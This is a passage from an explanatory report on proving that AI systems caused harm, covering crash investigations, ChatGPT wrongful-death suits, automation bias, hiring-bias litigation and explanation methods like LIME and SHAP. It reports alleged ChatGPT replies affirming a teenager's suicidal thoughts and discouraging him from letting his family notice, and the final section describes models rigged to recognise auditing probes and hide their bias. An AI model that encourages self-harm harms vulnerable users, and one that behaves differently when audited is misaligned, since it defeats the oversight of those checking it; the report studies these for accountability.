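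Two further design choices affected the final second. When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber said was meant to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, and not just to soften the impact.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. She told investigators that just before the crash she was attending to a tablet that displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and a streaming company's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

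The investigators then looked at why nobody had stopped her. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. It recorded these reviews only when it found a violation, so it couldn't document how often it had done them. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of this operator before the crash. Her supervisor went to the scene, but nobody at Uber asked the operator to take the drug test that company policy required, so that evidence was permanently lost.

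Other records help show whether the harm was foreseeable. Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Some people at the company clearly expected jaywalking, yet the software did not account for it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing causes at Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

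Some of the evidence came from simulating what the car would have done with different systems. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with this braking on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, and found that the car would have braked in time.

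Both companies had an interest in these results. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a car with the standard system either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably, which supports Volvo's result. Uber's simulation is harder to interpret because Uber had changed several features of the software by then. The result suggests that the changes together would have saved Herzberg, but it does not show which of the original design choices was decisive.

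The case also shows the risk of trusting a single record. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably more than the dashcam had captured. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable for any driver, but a police officer driving the car slowly could make out a stand-in for her from 637 feet away. The car's speed and motion data were better supported, because Volvo's own recorders matched Uber's.

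### Who holds the data

Uber handed over its records, but the victims' lawyers in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to fight for the records they needed. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

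Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy, according to a timeline that Electrek (2025) compiled from the trial transcript. Tesla said it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The car's computer had marked the data as deleted without erasing it. According to the technology news site ITC.ua, the hacker had warned the lawyers that just switching the unit on could destroy the evidence.

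According to ITC.ua, the data showed that Autopilot had registered the pedestrians before the impact. This helped the plaintiffs, who argued that the system was defective because it had failed to recognise the parked vehicle in its way and brake. They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which made drivers inattentive. In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla.

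According to a CBS News report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording*, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the most important evidence in the trial was a video that included the recovered data. They won, so they may be overstating its effect, and nobody can know what the jury would have decided without it. The only readily accessible copy of the file belonged to Tesla, the defendant, which was a problem for the plaintiffs whether the company was deceptive for years, as Electrek alleges, or merely lost track of the file.

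The jury awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). In February 2026, a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending after a round of briefs in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

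### Records of human decisions

The data from the Tempe crash show that the software held back braking for one second, but not why it was designed to do so. The NTSB had to rely on the explanation about false alarms that Uber gave after the fatal crash. A document from the time of the decision, setting out the alternatives and risks the engineers considered, would be better evidence because its writers could not have known about the crash.

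The computer scientist Joshua Kroll calls the underlying principle traceability. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), he argues that a system's makers have to be able to show how it worked, how they created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. In Tempe, traceability would let an investigator follow the records from the one-second delay back to the requirement it served, the tests behind it and the person who approved it. The investigator could then tell whether the engineers had overlooked a risk or knowingly accepted it.

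Several kinds of document can supply these links. Design documents give the reasons for a choice. Risk assessments show which harms the company expected, and sign-offs show who agreed to go ahead. Sidhu and colleagues add records of changes after release, registers of the risks a company has accepted, and the routes staff can use to escalate a concern. Trout and colleagues would use such records to ask whether a company ignored warnings from testing, or deployed the system for something it wasn't designed to do.

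Investigators also benefit from knowing whose job it was to act on a warning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must describe this allocation in their safety frameworks. If no one acts on a warning, investigators then at least know whom to question first.

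Most of these documents are internal. The main public ones are model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, and system cards, which cover the wider system and its safeguards. These cards show what the developer told people before the harm, but not what happened in a particular conversation. If the card for the pharmacy's model warned against using it for dosing advice, the pharmacy would bear much of the blame. The developer would come under scrutiny if its own tests had revealed dosing errors and the card left them out.

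Developers vary widely in how much they publish. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed some of the criteria and assessed several companies for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and how people use the models and with what effects. An investigator of harm would want to know about the training data and the models' use and effects. The index measures only what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still have excellent internal records, which a court could order it to produce.

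### Objections to relying on records

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), argue that seeing inside a system does not by itself make anyone accountable for it. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. A company can also hide important facts among many documents, and a snapshot of a changing system soon goes out of date. They would rather hold the whole arrangement of people and machines to account than look only inside the machine.

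The Tempe case partly supports them. Investigators had an unusually complete record that extended to company management, yet only the operator was held criminally liable. But without that record, it would have been much harder to show that anyone else was at fault. In the Tesla case, the data had an effect because a court could hear the evidence and award damages. Records are necessary for accountability, but somebody also needs the authority to demand them and impose consequences.

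Privacy is a more practical objection. People tell chat assistants about their health, money and relationships, and a log complete enough for an investigator would also be useful to a thief or an abusive employer. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting only redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions if they need them. Sidhu and colleagues caution that users may still be identifiable after their names are removed. Short storage periods are safer, but they hurt victims who come forward late. A reasonable compromise would be to delete routine conversations early and preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone reports harm, although this doesn't help people who discover the harm after the logs are deleted.

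Companies also object that logs and design documents contain trade secrets. That justifies keeping some of them from the public, but it is a weak reason to refuse an investigator. Uber's driving system was proprietary, and the NTSB still got the data it needed. For the most sensitive material, such as the model itself, Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

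The hardest objection to answer is that honest records can be used against the people who write them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain*, an October column for the news site Axios, that "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." An engineer's memo warning of a danger helps colleagues fix it, but if they don't, it can also help a plaintiff prove that the harm was foreseeable and that the company knowingly sold a dangerous product, which can lead to punitive damages. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to press for less candour. Trout and colleagues say that something similar has already happened in cyber insurance, where companies have hidden the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

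Warnings can also help a defendant. VandeHei and Allen note that AI companies will point to theirs as proof that they took the dangers seriously and tried to protect users. That defence will be more convincing if the records also show what the company did about each warning. Giving no warnings doesn't fully protect a company, because evidence of what it should have foreseen can turn up in unexpected places, such as Uber's training programme for operators.

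Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by separating the search for causes from the decision about who pays. US law already does this for transport accidents by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over those accidents. Trout and colleagues want governments to adjust liability and the rules on disclosing evidence in court so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy what they learn. Such protection should not cover every internal warning, because victims often have no other way to prove what a company knew. It seems better to protect the report of an independent investigation and leave the company's original logs and memos open to the courts, although engineers would still be nervous about what they put in writing.

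## Whether the system's output caused the injury

Good records can show what output an AI system gave someone, and replaying the system may show why, but neither can show what that person would have done if the output had been different. Even complete knowledge of the model would not settle this, because the model's computation ends with its output, and the injury also depends on the person who read the output, their circumstances and anyone who could have stepped in.

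In the pharmacy case, engineers can rerun the assistant but can't replay how the customer reacted to its answer. Evidence about whether that answer led to the injury has to come from elsewhere, such as the number of tablets missing from the pack. Engineers can also find out what a better-designed assistant would have answered, but a court then has to judge how this customer would have responded.

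How hard it is to show that a system's output caused an injury depends on how the output led to it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. If messages and medical records show that she followed the schedule, a doctor can probably explain how that led to her death. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. His case requires more guesswork, because it depends on when he would otherwise have seen a doctor and whether that would have been soon enough.

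### The lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

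The complaint quotes at length from chat logs in which Adam tells ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, and some replies affirm those thoughts or discourage him from letting his family notice. The complaint also says that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI relies on the same logs, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quotes selectively. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can read only the parts that either side chose to quote.

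The parents infer from these logs that ChatGPT drew their son away from people who could have helped him, and that a safer design would have saved his life. They blame particular decisions by OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's account of the complaint, the company had technology that blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. An amended complaint alleges that OpenAI also relaxed its rules for such conversations in the year before Adam died.

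OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and names other causes. It alleges that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he reached out to people around him who did not respond, and that he had raised his dose of a medicine known to carry a risk of suicidal thoughts in young people. It also alleges that he broke its terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

Even if all of them are true, ChatGPT could still be a cause. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. Adam's history can support either side. OpenAI can argue that he confided in a chatbot because he was already in danger, which is the problem of confounding again. His parents can reply that he had lived with these thoughts for years and that ChatGPT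 was what changed.

The order of events may help investigators. They can check whether Adam's messages became more hopeless before or after the disputed replies, and whether he withdrew from anyone after ChatGPT encouraged it. They could also send his messages to a version of the model with the older, stricter rules. But that experiment is reliable only up to the first reply that differs. After that, Adam might have written something else, or stopped typing and talked to someone, and testing the model can't show which he would have done.

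The plaintiffs face a further legal difficulty because US courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own free act, which broke the chain of legal causation. Courts made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had a duty to protect the person or had caused their mental illness.

Other cases raise the same questions. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a plaintiffs' motion that discusses eight cases, including five wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a separate suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The question in that suit is whether ChatGPT made this episode worse, not whether it caused his illness,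 and bipolar disorder can produce severe episodes without any chatbot.

Defendants will probably look closely at plaintiffs' private lives. In similar litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence can be relevant to causation, but it can also lead a jury to blame a family for a harm that had several causes.

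So far, statistics provide little evidence about whether a system's output caused an injury. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people. The figure indicates how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not how many of them it harmed, helped or did not affect.

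In early 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate the California cases, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over. There were 12 cases according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), and 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Lawyers were still filing new cases in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing plaintiffs, announced one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

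Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. That charge concerns what the company told the public, so the states may be able to win without proving what caused any one death.

### When a person approves the output

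In hospitals, banks and personnel departments, a system's output usually goes to a professional rather than directly to the person it affects. The company that built the system can then argue that the professional's decision caused the harm. How convincing that argument is depends on how much the professional used their own judgment.

People tend to over-rely on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. A hospital that adds a human check therefore gets much less protection than it might expect.

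Sometimes the person using a system has no real choice. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) points out that a system that only ranks job applicants still determines whom a recruiter sees, because recruiters look at the first few pages. Some tenant-screening products report that an applicant has failed without giving the landlord the details needed to judge the applicant. The paper also cites evidence that people over-rely more on systems that explain their decisions. An explanation meant as a safeguard can therefore make a wrong output more persuasive.

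An investigator can check whether a reviewer relied on the output in a particular case by looking at how long the reviewer spent on it, how often they overruled the system, and whether they wrote down their own view before seeing the system's. Someone who approved 400 recommendations in an hour and rejected none was hardly assessing them. In that case the output is a cause of the harm, and so is the reviewer, because a proper check would have stopped it.

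The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of a complex automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they reacted wrongly. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

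Operators can still be at fault under her argument. The operator in Tempe was careless, but Uber's decisions about staffing and supervision had made carelessness more likely. In a fair inquiry, investigators would ask whether the operator had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm, and who decided how much of each they had.

Blame that belongs to people can also shift to AI systems. Lima and colleagues mention the worry that this will happen if a manager can say that the computer decided.

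### Whether explanations change whom people blame

Some advocates of explainable AI expect explanations to direct blame towards the people responsible. Lima and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,153 participants in total.

In the first, 209 US residents read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system rejected. One group got no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and the third read that the system rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company using it deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

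The ordinary explanation did not detectably change how much participants blamed the developer, the company or the AI system. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. The differences between the groups accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and 1% for the system.

The second experiment had 406 new participants and set the story in a hospital. An AI system classified Taylor, who had symptoms of a heart attack, as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, gave a medical reason or cited her sex. In half the versions she later saw a doctor and received medication, and in the other half she died waiting. The reason given mattered most for blame of the developer (about 6% of the variation), while whether she died mattered most for blame of the hospital (7%). Each accounted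 for about 2% of the variation in blame of the AI system.

So people responded to what an explanation revealed, and merely being given one had little effect. That seems sensible, since a reason like "lack of experience" doesn't identify anyone new to blame. It also means a company could protect itself by having its system give bland reasons. Lima and colleagues warn that those in power may exploit explanations to shift responsibility away from themselves.

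The experiments have limits. The first could detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. Participants read short invented stories in which the AI system decided alone, and they could not check whether its explanation was true. A judge who hears experts on both sides for weeks might react differently. Still, the results suggest that an explanation will not help the public identify who was at fault unless it contains evidence about what someone did wrong.

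### A bombed school and a week of outages

Sometimes the public cannot tell whether an AI system contributed to a harm. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

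Those explanations imply different chains of causes. If old intelligence listed the school as a military site, analysts working without AI might have targeted it too. If the speed of AI-assisted targeting left no time to consider warnings, the use of AI was a cause even if the software handled its data correctly. The software itself might also have made an error.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). People over-rely on such systems, so a human's final approval does not rule out the AI as a cause. An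 investigator would need the target file with the dates of its images, a log of what Maven displayed, and a record of who approved the strike and how long they had. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the lack of public evidence against the software is only weak evidence that it was not at fault.

The technology outages of November 2026 show the opposite risk, of seeing AI as the common cause of events that may be unrelated. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The timing made people suspect AI. But according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages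 were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

AI may still be indirectly connected to the outage. AI systems have found many flaws in software, organisations are hurrying to fix them, and a hasty fix can break something. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. If that is right, AI was part of the chain of events that led to the outage, although it may have worked exactly as intended. Investigators would then most need to examine how the agency tested and installed the fix.

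### Harm that shows only in a group

With the outages, people saw a pattern that may not exist. People can also miss a real pattern because each individual case has an innocent explanation.

Suppose 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 equally qualified applicants over 40 apply for similar jobs, and a hiring tool recommends 300 of the younger group and 200 of the older. Any one of the 800 older applicants it didn't recommend might have been turned down anyway, and nothing in their file looks wrong. But at the younger group's rate, only 700 would have been turned down. If nothing else explains the difference, the older group lost about 100 recommendations because of the tool. For any one of the 800, though, the probability that they would have been recommended but for the tool's bias, known as the probability of necessity, may be as low as 100 in 800, or 12.5%. The difference in rates is therefore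 strong evidence of harm to the group but gives each member only a weak claim to compensation for a lost job.

A hiring tool can produce such a gap without anyone intending it. Developers often train these tools on the profiles of existing employees, according to KEYT, a US broadcaster. If those employees are mostly male or white, the tool may treat features that are associated with being male or white as signs of a good candidate.

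*Mobley v. Workday* is testing this kind of evidence in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no human reviewed the applications. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

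Judge Rita Lin rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The plaintiffs have to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Lin reasoned that the court need not examine each person's qualifications first, because whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants is a question about all of them.

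The order also defines the injury in a way that makes group evidence useful. Applicants who ask the court to stop the practice must show that the system denied them an equal chance to compete, but not that they would have got the job. Their individual qualifications could still matter when they claim damages.

This reduces what the plaintiffs must prove about each person, but they still need data. In filings of 10 November 2026, Workday argued that for most of the more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), reports that Workday also claimed the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could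 stand in for missing ages.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups of employers is a good idea, but these accounts are weak evidence because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers with the feature on, and then at similar employers with it off.

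The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to extend the case to classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday has asked the court to refuse and to break up the existing group alleging age discrimination. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually, and each would have to find evidence of discrimination in a file that may show nothing unusual.

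## Explaining a single decision from its inputs

A rejected applicant may be able to find out which details in her file led a system to reject her, even if nothing in it looks unusual. She needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Some methods study the model's internal computation. The three best-known ones, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, mostly change the input, run the model again and compare the results.

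Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or more. One applicant has a low income and lives in a postcode where many borrowers have defaulted. An expert with access to the model replaces her income, her postcode or both with those of a typical applicant.

| Income | Postcode | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
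| Typical | Typical | 0.10 | Loan |
| Hers | Typical | 0.30 | Loan |
| Typical | Hers | 0.40 | Loan |
| Hers | Hers | 0.80 | Refusal |

Machine-learning researchers use the word "features" for inputs such as income and postcode. With two features, four runs of the model cover every combination of keeping or changing each one. Real models use dozens or hundreds of features, so people need a way to summarize the results.

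### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by changing or removing parts at random.
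3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

LIME finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). f is the original model, L is the error of g on the altered copies, π weights each copy by its closeness to the original input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

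In the loan example, if all four versions of the application count equally, the best-fitting sum gives income a weight of 0.30 and postcode 0.40. If the expert leaves out the version in which both features differ from the original application, the weights become 0.40 and 0.50. The bank's model hasn't changed, only the expert's definition of "near". Chance also affects the result, because LIME draws its copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty.

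LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of the image behind each prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An investigator could use LIME in the same way to check, for example, whether a medical system responds to a hospital's label on an X-ray instead of the lungs.

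### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, which researchers have also proposed for dividing responsibility between parties. In SHAP, features take the place of the parties, and each gets the average of what it adds to the score over every possible order. The value for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

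M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For the loan, income and postcode can be added in two orders. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first (0.30 − 0.10) and 0.40 if it comes after postcode (0.80 − 0.40), so its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. Postcode adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after income, so its value is 0.40. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the applicant's score and the typical applicant's.

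Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of assigning values to features has this property together with two others: a missing feature always gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof doesn't show that the values are correct in any sense beyond having these three properties.

Users also have to decide whom to compare the applicant with, which the proof doesn't settle. A comparison with wealthy applicants would give income a larger value. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to check, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. To keep the calculation manageable, it often assumes that features are independent. It may then test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

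### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements so that they could understand a decision, contest it or do better next time. The method searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

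λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output for x′ is close to the desired output y′. The second term is the distance between x′ and the real input x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. They then looked for the smallest changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, one answer included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. They got sensible answers by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people.

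Explaining how different inputs would have changed a prediction can expose discrimination. For example, one network would have given a Black student with an exam score of 28 an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This shows that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. An explanation that doesn't mention race doesn't rule out such dependence, because it describes only one way of changing the output and there may be others.

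### Different answers to different questions

The applicant in the loan example would have got the loan if either their income or their postcode had been typical. Income and postcode are therefore equally but-for causes of the refusal, but SHAP gives postcode a higher value.

The two results are compatible because SHAP divides up a difference in scores, while the but-for method tests whether the decision would have changed. Using one result in place of the other can lead to mistakes. The table shows that her score with a typical income would have been 0.40, so the bank would have lent her the money. A lawyer for the bank might instead subtract income's SHAP value of 0.30 from her score of 0.80, get 0.50 and wrongly argue that the bank would have refused her whatever her income.

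The subtraction fails because the two features reinforce each other. Low income alone adds 0.20 and the postcode alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.70. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally between them, so their separate values don't show that it came from the combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate values can misrepresent even very simple models when features are correlated, and proposes giving values to groups of features as well.

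None of these results predicts what would happen if the applicant's real income changed, because the expert changed only one number in a file. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also move house, or lose credit for long service with one employer, and the model may respond to all of these changes. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such connections because an accurate causal model of people's lives is very hard to build. Changing only the input is the right test, though, when the file contains a mistake. If a clerk typed the applicant's income wrongly, correcting that number shows exactly how the mistake affected her score.

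Changing one input at a time can also miss discrimination. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race influences where university applicants live, and their address influences admission. Changing only the race in an applicant's file leaves the address the same, so the test misses any effect that race has through address.

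### How often the methods disagree

People who use several of these methods on the same decision often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often run into this. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

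The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. But the LIME and SHAP rankings were very similar for images, with a correlation of 0.90.

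Krishna and colleagues also asked people who work with these methods how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do. In a lawsuit, each side's expert could pick the method that suits their client and truthfully call it standard.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That might spare engineers some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong. Their agreement is also weaker evidence when someone has trained the model to produce it. Usually nobody knows the right explanation, so there is nothing to check the methods against. Researchers were still looking for ways around that problem in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025).

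### Hiding a biased model

A company can also rig a model to produce explanations that look harmless. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with models that decided purely by race or, for loans, by sex. They trained a detector to distinguish real people's data from the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create. The biased model decided whenever the detector recognised a real person, and a harmless model handled the rest, so the harmless model's behaviour shaped the explanation.

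| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (US communities) | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 91% | 85% |

The percentages are the share of test cases in which the trick stopped the explanation from ranking race or sex first. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original biased models in every real case. The models built to fool SHAP matched the original decisions in 75% to 91% of cases, so the trick sometimes changed decisions it was supposed to preserve.

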